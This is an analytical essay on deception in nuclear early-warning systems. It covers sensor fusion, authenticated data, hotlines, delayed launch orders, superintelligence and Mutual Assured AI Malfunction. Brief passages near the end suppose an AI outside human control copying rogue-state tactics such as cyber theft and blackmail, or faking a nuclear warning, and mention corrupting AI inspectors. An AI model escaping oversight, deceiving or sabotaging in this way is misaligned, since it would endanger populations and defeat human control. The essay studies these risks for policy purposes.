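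Dumbacher also groups together errors that need different remedies. Developers can test how often a model reports a nonexistent attack when no one is trying to deceive it, but such tests are a poor guide to how it will handle a forger who adapts to them. Keeping AI out of the warning system would prevent the model's own errors but would not stop anyone from sending a deepfake, and it might deprive analysts of a tool for exposing one.

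Dumbacher's case is most persuasive on speed. Because the United States has a second-strike force, its leaders can put accuracy ahead of a quick response. They would then have less need for software that saves a few minutes at the risk of an error nobody understands. A state with few survivable weapons would find it harder to put accuracy first, and might adopt AI for warning even if it had the same doubts about the technology's reliability.

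## Defences against faked warnings and what they cost

Even a state that kept AI out of its warning system would have to guard against false radar echoes, forged messages and staged events. A state can make fakes harder to produce or easier to expose, or limit the harm they do when leaders believe them. Some defences take time that a leader may not have, some reveal secrets to a rival, and some make the state more likely to miss a real attack.

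| Defence | What it does | Which results it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of sensor must agree | Makes faking harder | False alarms | Time, and more missed attacks |
| Authenticated data | Makes faking harder | False alarms, missed attacks and misattribution that come from forged or altered messages | Guarding and replacing keys |
| Red teams and specially protected links | Makes faking harder | All four | Money, and a list of weaknesses to keep secret |
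| Call-backs and hotlines | Makes fakes easier to expose | False alarms and misattribution | Time |
| Launch notices and shared data | Makes fakes easier to expose | False alarms and misattribution | Secrecy |
| Human control of launch | Makes a believed fake less dangerous | False alarms, in part | Time |
| Survivable forces | Makes a believed fake less dangerous | All four | Money |
| Deciding after confirmation | Makes a believed fake less dangerous | False alarms and lost trust | Weapons, and perhaps leaders, lost in a real attack |

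### Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree

Dual phenomenology makes an attack harder to fake, because the deceiver must fool a satellite and a radar together. But if operators won't believe an alarm until both sensors confirm it, a deceiver can hide a real attack by keeping just one of them from detecting it.

Suppose that a rival can fool any one sensor 10 percent of the time (an invented figure), either by faking a signal or by hiding one, and that its success against each sensor is independent of its success against the others.

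| Operators believe an attack is real if it appears on | A fake attack succeeds | A real attack stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 19% | 1% |
| Both of two sensors | 1% | 19% |
| At least two of three sensors | 2.8% | 2.8% |

A state with two sensors has to choose whether to guard more against false alarms or missed attacks. A third sensor gives reasonable protection against both, but only if it works on a different physical principle from the others and shares no computers with them. These requirements make it expensive.

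The rule also works less well for bombers and cruise missiles than for ballistic missiles. Richter and Tom point out that bombers and cruise missiles give off much less heat, so infrared satellites may not supply the second piece of evidence. A state that insisted on it could miss such an attack.

### Why China probably lacks the rule

China has built infrared satellites and large radars. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power, these systems are meant to let China fire back before the first enemy warhead explodes. China therefore has the equipment for dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom, writing in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, doubt that its procedures require the two types of sensor to agree.

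Their main reason is Chinese researchers' interest in data fusion, in which software combines measurements from many sensors into one assessment. Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps working if a sensor fails, and saves time. However, an officer who sees only the combined assessment may not be able to tell which sensors support it.

An invented example shows how this could help a deceiver. Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 10,000 before any alarm. A forged satellite signal multiplies those odds by a million, and the radar's failure to detect anything divides them by 100. The fusion software then reports that an attack is about 50 percent likely. Under dual phenomenology, operators would reject the alarm because the radar had detected nothing.

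Chinese military writing also gives priority to speed. A 2018 study of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that Chinese writers, unlike American analysts, worried mainly about missed attacks. More recently, a Chinese military university praised an official at a Rocket Force research academy for removing security measures that slowed command. Several Chinese analysts hope that AI will tell real attacks from false ones, which would reduce false alarms without slowing the response.

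Richter and Tom also found signs of caution. A 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, which Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have. They admit they can't be confident about procedures China keeps secret. They would think it more likely that China uses the rule if they saw evidence that officers treat the fused verdict only as advice, or that separate software assesses each type of sensor. The rule's absence from published journals is weak evidence that China doesn't use it, since a military has little reason to publish its rules for believing an alarm.

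The hope that AI will recognise false alarms is more reasonable for accidents than for fakes designed to fool it.

### Authenticated data and broken codes

Authentication protects messages between sensors and their users. One common method is the digital signature. The sender's equipment uses a secret key to calculate a number from the message, and the receiver checks that number with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one digit of the message. A forger without the secret key can't sign a new message.

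Signatures would have exposed the altered digits of June 1980 if NORAD's computers had signed the messages before they reached the faulty component. Signatures alone would not have exposed Stuxnet's replay of old readings, because an old message still has its genuine signature. The sender must also include the time or a serial number in each signed message so that the receiver can reject old ones.

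A valid signature shows where a message came from, but the message may still be false. A radar that detects a false echo will sign its report as usual. The hackers who sent fake alerts in Kyiv used the operator's own workstation, so their messages would probably have passed a signature check too. Authentication can also cause a missed attack if a lost key or a faulty clock makes the receiver reject a real warning.

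Signatures also depend on mathematics that someone may learn to break. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

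The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each bit doubles the work of breaking a key, so a key meant to take 2^128 steps to break would take only 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an older cryptographic method. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that one gets past older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns breaking many keys at once.

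These discoveries do not show that anyone can forge a nuclear warning. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and US government standards had ruled out new signatures with 1024-bit RSA keys after 2013. A forger would also need access to the link. States can avoid relying on the mathematics behind these signatures by giving both ends of a link the same secret key in advance, but they then have to deliver and guard every key.

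The speed of the discoveries is more worrying, because a method that had survived two years of review lost its designers' confidence in a day, while a warning satellite may stay in orbit for more than a decade. Designers therefore need to make signature methods easy to replace. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, that even the aircraft that serve as American command posts need constant upgrades to their encryption. Until operators can replace a broken method, they have reason to doubt genuine messages, even if no rival has exploited the weakness.

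### Assuming that a rival will get in

Matteucci (2021), in *Protecting Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Below the Threshold of Armed Conflict*, argues that the United States should plan as if rivals will compromise its nuclear command and warning networks. The study, for the Institute for Defense Analyses, draws on visits to US Strategic Command and about 25 earlier interviews with specialists.

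In 2018 the United States reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks on its warning systems. Matteucci doubts that this threat would deter a secret intrusion, because the victim might not notice it or know whom to blame.

If the government can't afford to protect everything equally well, Matteucci would concentrate money and expertise on a "thin line" of the most important equipment. Red teams, groups of friendly experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would test this equipment continually and stay in their jobs long enough to understand it. Commanders would also prepare for crises in which their information is wrong and the attacker is unknown.

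A thin line could give leaders at least one source that a deceiver can't reach, but attackers may find it easier to enter everything outside it. Red teams also produce a list of weaknesses that a rival would want to steal. The system also keeps changing, and Hays warns that replacing old analogue equipment with digital networks brings new vulnerabilities as well as greater speed.

### Asking the supposed attacker

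A forged phone call is one of the easiest fakes to expose, because the recipient can hang up and call the supposed sender on a number already on file. An impostor usually can't answer that call, even if he can imitate a minister's voice. Indian officials reportedly began this check when the 2008 hoax caller tried to reach their foreign minister, but Pakistani officials put his call through to their president.

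Hotlines make the same check faster. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China need a habit of talking before an emergency. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, also runs CATALINK, a project to build a communications system that would keep working during a crisis.

Leaders can use a hotline to establish that a message was forged, but not to confirm that a rival's denial of an attack is honest. A leader who believed a false denial would miss the attack. Hotlines are most useful when a third party faked the warning, because both governments then gain by finding out who did it.

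Launch data give a leader better evidence than a rival's denial. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. The alarm over Norway's research rocket in 1995 showed that such notice must reach radar crews as well as the foreign ministry.

The United States and Russia have also tried sharing warnings as they arise. At the end of 1999, Russian officers joined Americans in Colorado to watch for launches, in case computers misread the year 2000 and raised false alarms. In 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to build a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

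Sharing data works well against false alarms caused by accidents or third parties, since neither government wants the alarm to continue. It is less reliable if the other government is the deceiver, because that government can falsify what it sends. Sharing also reveals what a state's sensors can detect, which could help a rival fool them.

### Keeping people in control

None of the checks described so far helps if software launches missiles before anyone has carried out those checks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that France, China, Britain and the United States have said that they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. Hays reports that Congress has adopted a policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

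Human control prevents an automatic launch, but it doesn't make the evidence more accurate. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) imagines a sergeant at a US warning base in 2028. The sergeant used to check each alarm against the sensors' raw data, but new machine-learning tools have made the data inaccessible. The software reports a missile, and the sergeant has less than two minutes to evaluate the report and pass it on. The sergeant is still in control, but can no longer make the kind of check that ended the alarm of June 1980.

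People may also stop checking even when they can. Horowitz describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants monitored a system with or without an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and people who had it did worse than those without it. They missed events the aid failed to flag, and followed its bad advice even when completely reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, misplaced confidence in how the American Patriot air-defence system identified aircraft led to deaths from friendly fire.

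Human control is a much stronger defence if operators have the original data, time to examine it and training in how the software fails. Horowitz suggests that in missile warning it may be useful for operators to trust a good algorithm slightly less than it deserves. However, they may then dismiss a correct report.

### Forces that can wait

A state with a secure second-strike force doesn't have to recognise a deception immediately. It can wait for a false alarm to pass, retaliate after an attack that its sensors missed, and investigate before it blames anyone. It can also still deter a rival after it stops trusting its warning system. Such a force therefore reduces the danger from all four results of deception, but it is very expensive.

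AI could make these forces easier to find, but Horowitz doubts that drones and software could track them well enough for a surprise attack. To destroy a rival's mobile missile launchers, an attacker would have to locate all of them at about the same time, send their positions to its weapons, and hit them before they moved. Tracking submarines would require a very large number of sensors. Small underwater vehicles have little power, and communicating through water is difficult.

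Horowitz warns that this judgement depends on how quickly AI and related technologies improve. In a 2017 survey cited in the article, AI researchers expected on average that an algorithm would take about 45 years to be able to do mathematical research on its own. Nine years later, Claude Mythos Preview found the attack on HAWK with the help of a single researcher. Batteries and underwater communication may not improve as quickly, but a state shouldn't rely on forecasts of slow AI progress to keep its submarines hidden.

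### Deciding only after an attack is confirmed

Since 1979, the United States has had the option of launching under attack. Falcone and colleagues explain that a launch takes at least five minutes, which leaves about 25 minutes of a long-range missile's 30-minute flight for detection, assessment and a decision. They want to replace launch under attack with "decide under attack", a proposal by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD.

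On receiving a warning, the president could order some or all of the nuclear forces to retaliate after a delay. If the attack proved real, the forces would carry out the order even if the president had died or lost contact with them. If no weapons landed, the president would cancel the order. The president could also leave the bombers on the ground at first, to avoid alarming the other side.

Falcone and colleagues argue that the United States can wait before responding. They cite simulations in which hundreds of its silo-based missiles survived a first strike. Another analysis found that the country would have more warheads per remaining target after a Russian attack than before, partly because many Russian silos would then be empty.

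An example with invented numbers shows what the delayed order adds. Suppose a president receives 1,000 convincing alarms, half real and half faked. In 10 percent of real attacks, the president is left unable to give orders, but enough weapons always survive to retaliate. Normally, 1 percent of cancellations fail to reach the forces.

| Policy | Retaliation without an attack | Attacks without retaliation |
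|---|---|---|
| Launch before impact | 500 | 0 |
| Wait for explosions, then decide | 0 | 50 |
| Delayed order | 5 | 0 |
| Delayed order, with a deceiver who blocks 20 percent of cancellations | 100 | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness that Falcone and colleagues acknowledge. A deceiver could fake an attack on several systems, wait for the delayed order, and then cut communications so that the president couldn't cancel it. They reply that the delay would give the president time to find another way to send the cancellation, and that a fake attack would not have destroyed the alternatives. This reply is much less reassuring if the backup links are not truly separate and the deceiver has already broken into them.

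A delayed order also carries some of the risk of the Soviet Perimeter system. By most accounts, as Horowitz describes them, Perimeter would detect a nuclear attack and try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Under Falcone and colleagues' proposal, a president would have to give the order first, but in both arrangements silence allows the launch to proceed.

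Simply waiting avoids that risk, but only if someone able to give a lawful order survives. American command aircraft exist partly for this purpose, and crews on some of them can launch land-based missiles if the ground posts are gone. Hays notes that these aircraft depend on airfields, refuelling and safe airspace, all of which a large attack could threaten. Protecting the aircraft better would reduce a president's need for a delayed order.

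Waiting could also weaken deterrence if a rival concluded that it could destroy American missiles in their silos. Falcone and colleagues expect waiting to strengthen deterrence against a rival that hopes to combine an attack with deception, because confusing the president would gain the rival less if the United States could still retaliate later. Both effects depend on what the rival believes about the surviving forces, and a country with few survivable weapons could not convincingly promise to retaliate later.

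Confirmation doesn't solve misattribution either, because an explosion proves that an attack has happened but may not show who was responsible. The proposal helps mainly by giving investigators more time.

### How insecure forces encourage risky uses of AI

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike force, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that expects to be able to retaliate gains little by responding a few minutes sooner. A state that fears losing its leaders or weapons in a first strike has more reason to let software assess a warning, or even launch automatically.

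By this reasoning, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would find automation more tempting than the United States does. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo, could stem from its weakness in conventional forces. China also seems to fit the argument, because its long reliance on a small arsenal encouraged it to plan for a fast response.

The danger also changes as a technology matures. Horowitz expects people to trust a new system too much at first, then too little once its failures become known, and only later to match their expectations to its performance. A state might therefore believe new software that reports a nonexistent attack, then, after learning of such failures, ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm.

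Horowitz presents this as a prediction and says there is too little evidence to test it. Other motives could matter more than insecurity. Armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control, so even a vulnerable state might avoid automation. An autocrat with secure weapons might still want automation, because software would be less likely than an officer to disobey.

If Horowitz is right, a state that gets better at finding its rival's submarines may endanger itself. The rival could respond by relying on faster and less thorough warning software, which a third party might then deceive into reporting an attack.

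### What lapsed with New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Under Article X, each side had promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", mainly the satellites used to check compliance. The treaty's end removed a legal protection for satellites, although it had not directly forbidden faking an attack or tampering with a warning radar.

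Nothing has replaced New START. In February, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. When those six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main provisions, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

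Two older agreements with no expiry date deal with interference more directly. In 1971 Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1989 they agreed that their armed forces would avoid interfering with each other's command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. China is not a party to either agreement.

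On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), doesn't mention warning systems. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, note that the declaration gave no timetable and that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller.

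A ban on faking warnings would be hard to enforce, because the victim might not be able to tell an attack from a malfunction. Horowitz suggests starting with an agreement to share information about accidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on a Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. States may hesitate to do even this, because explaining an accident can reveal how a system works.

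### American and Chinese talks in autumn 2026

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next round was due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

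US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either country should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its AI models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after an alert. The governments would also need to authenticate alerts, or a third party could use the channel to send a false one.

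Military officials have worked separately on crisis communications. At the September summit, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on the subject, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Officers and officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels, according to the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In mid-November, Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the US administration were slowing work on the memorandum.

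In 2024, President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. On 20 November 2026, after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described a broader understanding between Xi and President Trump. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first refers to human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later only to the launch of a "major military operation". The narrower version would leave out the software that interprets sensors and writes reports. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

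People made every decision when Pakistan went on alert over a hoax call in 2008, so requiring human involvement would not have prevented that alert. Nothing officials have said about the incident channel or the Trump–Xi understanding commits either country to leave the other's warning systems alone.

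## Would engineered misperception replace accidental error between superintelligent rivals?

Most of the well-known nuclear false alarms were accidents, and the public record contains no faked warning of a strategic missile attack. Superintelligence could reverse this pattern by removing accidental errors while leaving rivals able to deceive each other. Engineered misperception would then be the main way that warning systems cause deterrence to fail.

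The argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligent operators would make accidental false alarms and missed attacks rare.
2. A rival could still produce fakes that the operators could not expose in time.
3. Some actor would gain by using them.
4. At least one state would posture its forces so that a fake it believed led to a strike.

The last premise applies only to faked attacks, because a deceiver who hides a real attack wants the victim to do nothing. The argument as a whole is an inference, since nobody has observed two superintelligent rivals. Researchers have written about parts of it, mostly with present-day AI in mind.

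### Accidents that superintelligence might not prevent

A superintelligence should catch most equipment faults, but people can also make mistakes when their information is accurate.

Writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could cause such a war by amplifying ordinary human errors, such as psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of deaths.

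In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) report survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Participants imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but that a nuclear strike on a major Iranian city could end sooner and with no further American troop deaths. The strike was supported by 31.6 percent of participants told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent of a separate group told it would kill 2 million.

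When participants later compared the two strikes directly, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent because the smaller strike looked better by comparison. Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information alone cannot ensure that leaders give enough weight to the suffering it describes.

This is a strong objection to the idea that superintelligence would prevent nuclear war, but a weaker one to the idea that it would prevent accidental misperception, because a leader who knows the facts and still chooses to strike has not misperceived anything. The participants were also members of the public imagining a war, so their answers do not show how often leaders would misread an alarm.

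Another of Slovic and Lin's examples does involve accidental misperception. During a military exercise, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official thinks they may be preparing for an attack. A superintelligent adviser could explain why an exercise was more likely, but the official might not listen. Such accidents would become rare only if people trusted the adviser, and that trust would also make the adviser a more valuable target for a deceiver.

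Better sensors would not help with accidental actions, as opposed to mistaken perceptions. In one set of simulated nuclear crises between AI models, the designer sometimes made a player's move more aggressive than the player had intended. The opponent saw the move but not the intention. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that these accidents could only escalate a crisis and began only after it had reached the nuclear threshold. The simulation is therefore poor evidence of how common such accidents would be. But if one did happen, a superintelligence would correctly detect the aggressive act and still have to work out whether its rival had meant it.

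### Whether deceivers could still succeed

Between equally able rivals, faking a mass missile attack should be harder than exposing the fake. Better analysis may also help with more than exposing fakes. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) argues that deterrence is more likely to fail when states have incomplete information or misperceive each other. AI that judged a rival's capabilities and intentions more accurately would therefore strengthen deterrence, as long as the algorithms were reliable and the data unbiased.

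A deceiver would try to prevent those conditions from holding. The second premise is also more plausible for easier deceptions, such as hiding preparations or creating ambiguity, than for fully imitating a missile attack.

The main objection to the third premise is that faking an attack invites retaliation, and the third parties with the least to lose usually lack the skill to deceive a nuclear power.

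Superintelligence could create an exception. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an AI outside human control could copy the tactics of rogue states, including cyber theft and blackmail. They do not suggest that it would fake a nuclear warning, but it might have the skill to do so and would have no cities to lose. It would still need a motive, and a nuclear war could destroy the data centres and power stations it depended on.

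The fourth premise is doubtful for states with secure second-strike forces, because they can wait for confirmation. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power, because that state could isolate its command systems from outside networks. An attempt to disable every weapon might leave dozens of warheads usable. If leaders believed this, they would have little reason to launch on a warning.

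Some states might choose a hair-trigger posture anyway to make their threats more believable, and a deceiver would need only one state to do so. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. But Lonergan explains that if a state hands decisions to AI in a way it cannot easily reverse, a rival may doubt that its own restraint will keep it safe, and nobody may be able to stop the punishment once it begins.

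### A larger share of a smaller risk

Engineered misperception could become the main cause of deterrence failure even as the world became much safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accidental misperception causes deterrence to fail in 1 percent of years and engineered misperception in 0.05 percent. Engineered misperception then accounts for about 5 percent of the total annual risk of 1.05 percent.

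If superintelligent operators cut the risk of accidental failure to 0.01 percent a year and the risk of engineered failure stayed the same, the engineered share of the total risk would rise to 83 percent. The total would fall to 0.06 percent a year, and the chance of at least one failure in a century would drop from about 65 percent to 6 percent.

| Situation | Accidental failures per year | Engineered failures per year | Total | Engineered share |
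|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before superintelligence | 1% | 0.05% | 1.05% | 5% |
| Accidents become rare | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.06% | 83% |
| People still misread accurate information | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.55% | 9% |
| Operators also expose most fakes | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.015% | 33% |
| Engineered failures rise tenfold | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.51% | 98% |
| Engineered failures rise 21-fold | 0.01% | 1.04% | 1.05% | 99% |

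The third row shows how accidents could remain the main cause if human error limited the benefits of better machine analysis. In the fourth row, the operators are good at detecting both faults and fakes, so the total risk is lowest, and accidents again cause most of it.

The share of failures that are engineered helps a government decide what to fix next. With the total risk at 0.06 percent a year, removing every remaining accident would reduce it by 0.01 percentage points, while halving engineered failures would reduce it by 0.025. To judge whether superintelligence had made deterrence safer, the government would need to know the total risk. Engineered failures would have to become about 21 times as common to cancel the benefit of fewer accidents.

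### How reliable alarms make faking more worthwhile

Engineered failures might become more common as accidental errors become rarer. Leaders have reason to ignore a warning system that is often wrong, so faking its alarms achieves little. They have more reason to believe a system that rarely errs by accident, and a deceiver can exploit that trust.

Suppose that over many crises a warning system correctly reports 90 real attacks, and that a commander retaliates only if an alarm is at least 90 percent likely to be real. Suppose also that everyone knows how often each kind of alarm occurs. The commander will then act on the alarms only if at most 10 of them are false, whatever the cause. Finally, suppose that a deceiver wants to cause as many mistaken retaliations as possible.

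| Accidental false alarms | Most fakes the commander would tolerate | Mistaken retaliations | Engineered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 0 | None |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

With 50 accidental alarms, any alarm is only 64 percent likely to be real, so the commander ignores them all and misses the 90 real attacks. With eight accidental alarms, the commander retaliates after every alarm, and the deceiver can add two fakes. Cutting accidental alarms to one lets the deceiver add nine fakes, so in this worst case engineered errors fully replace accidental ones and the number of mistaken retaliations stays at ten.

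The commander could prevent this by raising the threshold as the system improved. At a threshold of 98 percent, the commander would tolerate only one false alarm, and the remaining accident would already be that one. If the deceiver added fakes anyway, the commander would stop believing the alarms and miss real attacks. Few deceivers want to be attacked, and none could control a warning system this precisely, so the example shows a limit on the damage and is not a forecast.

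A deceiver can also choose when to act. Suppose severe crises occupy 1 percent of the time, and a leader would retaliate after 20 percent of false alarms in a crisis but only 0.1 percent otherwise. An accidental alarm at a random moment would then have about a 0.3 percent chance of causing retaliation. A fake alarm timed for a crisis would have a 20 percent chance, about 67 times as high.

Fewer accidents would also make deception harder, because a fake could no longer pass as one of many malfunctions. If a system had 100 unexplained faults a year, its operators might not notice a rival testing a small fake among them. With only one such fault every ten years, they would probably investigate each one closely, making it much harder for the rival to test a method before relying on it.

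That scrutiny could cause misattribution. If investigators knew that five out of six false alarms were deliberate, they would have good reason to suspect a rival after each one, and they would be wrong about the one caused by a fault. A superintelligence might find the fault and clear the rival, but a government that had spent years preparing for deception might not believe the explanation.

Nobody has measured how often states would fake alarms as warning systems improved. A rise is plausible, because reliable alarms are more useful to a deceiver. A 21-fold rise would be harder to explain, because a victim who is more likely to believe the fake is also more likely to retaliate.

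### Geist's deception-dominant world

Deception might even make deterrence more stable by helping to hide nuclear forces, which some analysts fear AI will make too easy to find. Lin cites Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control official, who worries that widespread sensors and large-scale data analysis are making missiles and submarines vulnerable. States with vulnerable forces would be more tempted to launch on warning.

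In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Geist expects AI to be more useful for hiding nuclear forces than for finding them. In what Geist calls a deception-dominant world, states would protect their weapons by confusing their rivals' sensors and analysts. They might use decoys, false signals and images that mislead a rival's software. A rival that could not find all of a state's missiles would expect retaliation and have less reason to attack.

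Suppose a state has 50 missile launchers and 200 convincing decoys, and a rival has 150 accurate warheads. Without the decoys, the rival could aim three warheads at each launcher. If it had to choose targets at random among all 250 objects, it would hit about 30 launchers and leave 20 able to retaliate.

Lonergan describes Geist's idea as a "fog of war machine" that could allow nuclear deterrence to hold. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase but list such a machine among the AI superweapons that could upset the strategic balance. The effect depends largely on what a state conceals. Hiding a submarine's position protects its ability to retaliate, while hiding an attack denies the victim the chance to respond before impact.

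The same tool can do both. If the state in the example moved its decoys along with its launchers during a crisis, it would look to the rival as if 250 launchers were leaving their bases. The rival might think an attack was coming and strike first. A rival that knew about the decoys might make the opposite mistake and dismiss real preparations as another trick.

States can reduce this overlap. Cameras and sonar are useful for finding hidden forces, while infrared satellites and early-warning radars detect missiles in flight. A state can therefore hide a submarine without interfering with the sensors that would warn its rival of an attack. The separation weakens if the rival feeds data from all these sensors into one program, since a decoy meant to protect a launcher could then change the program's estimate of whether war is about to begin.

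Geist also describes deliberately creating situations that support several contradictory explanations. A government considering a first strike might hold back if it could not tell which explanation was true. But a government that already feared an attack could find the same ambiguity frightening and might act before resolving it.

Whether this kind of deception reduced the total risk would depend on how much it helped states wait before striking. Suppose it tripled the number of convincing fakes, but better-protected forces cut the chance that a fake led to a strike from 10 percent to 2 percent. The risk from faked attacks would fall by 40 percent. If the chance fell only to 5 percent, the risk would rise by 50 percent.

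To feel safe waiting, a state must also believe that its forces are hidden. A rival that found the state's submarines would probably keep the discovery secret, so its silence would do little to reassure the state. A rival might also plant false evidence that it had found them, hoping to force concessions. The frightened state could then adopt launch on warning even though its submarines were still hidden.

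### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States racing to build superintelligence would also watch each other's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no major power would accept a rival gaining overwhelming military superiority or losing control of a dangerous AI. They predict that states will sabotage a rival's project before either happens, and that the threat of sabotage will deter rivals from racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

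Hendrycks and colleagues propose an escalation ladder that starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data, and then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies. Physical attacks and threats to targets unrelated to AI come last. They think AI projects are so vulnerable that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already exists, and they see it as an addition to nuclear deterrence. Unlike nuclear retaliation, the sabotage is meant to happen before the feared event.

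Delaney considers a case in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China will take action that delays American development by at least six months, and if it does, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. These are personal judgements about an unprecedented situation, but they show that someone can find each step likely and still doubt the whole argument.

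### Whether states can see a rival's progress

MAIM needs its own warning system, because a state must know when a rival's project has become dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that detecting this is harder than the proposal suggests. Chips and data centres are visible, but new algorithms are harder to see and can matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a capable model built at much lower cost than leading American models.

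A breakthrough could also come too quickly for spies to report it, and the work might be spread across many laboratories. Spying could even worsen the race, because an agent sent to monitor a project might steal its methods.

As in nuclear warning, a state could raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new model design and respond too late. Each side could then feel pressure to act first because it would expect the other to do the same. Lonergan adds that states may lack reliable signs that a rival is close to a decisive advance, partly because progress may have no clear threshold.

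Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 200 large AI projects are secret attempts to build superintelligence. A spy agency flags nine of them, but it also flags 19 of the 190 ordinary projects, or 10 percent. A flagged project then has only a 32 percent chance (9 in 28) of being one of the secret attempts.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that the proposal would reduce the danger through inspections, talks about unacceptable behaviour and an agreed escalation ladder. They write that most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to respond.

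*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes AI inspectors that would examine a project on site and report only whether it complied with agreed limits. This could let a state prove its restraint without revealing its secrets. The AI Frontiers article objects that such inspectors do not yet exist and may arrive too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM would not make rival projects visible. But most of their reply concerns uncertainty that arises without deception, and inspections would also have to withstand deception. A state that could corrupt the inspector, or show it only part of a project, might gain more trust than it had before inspections began.

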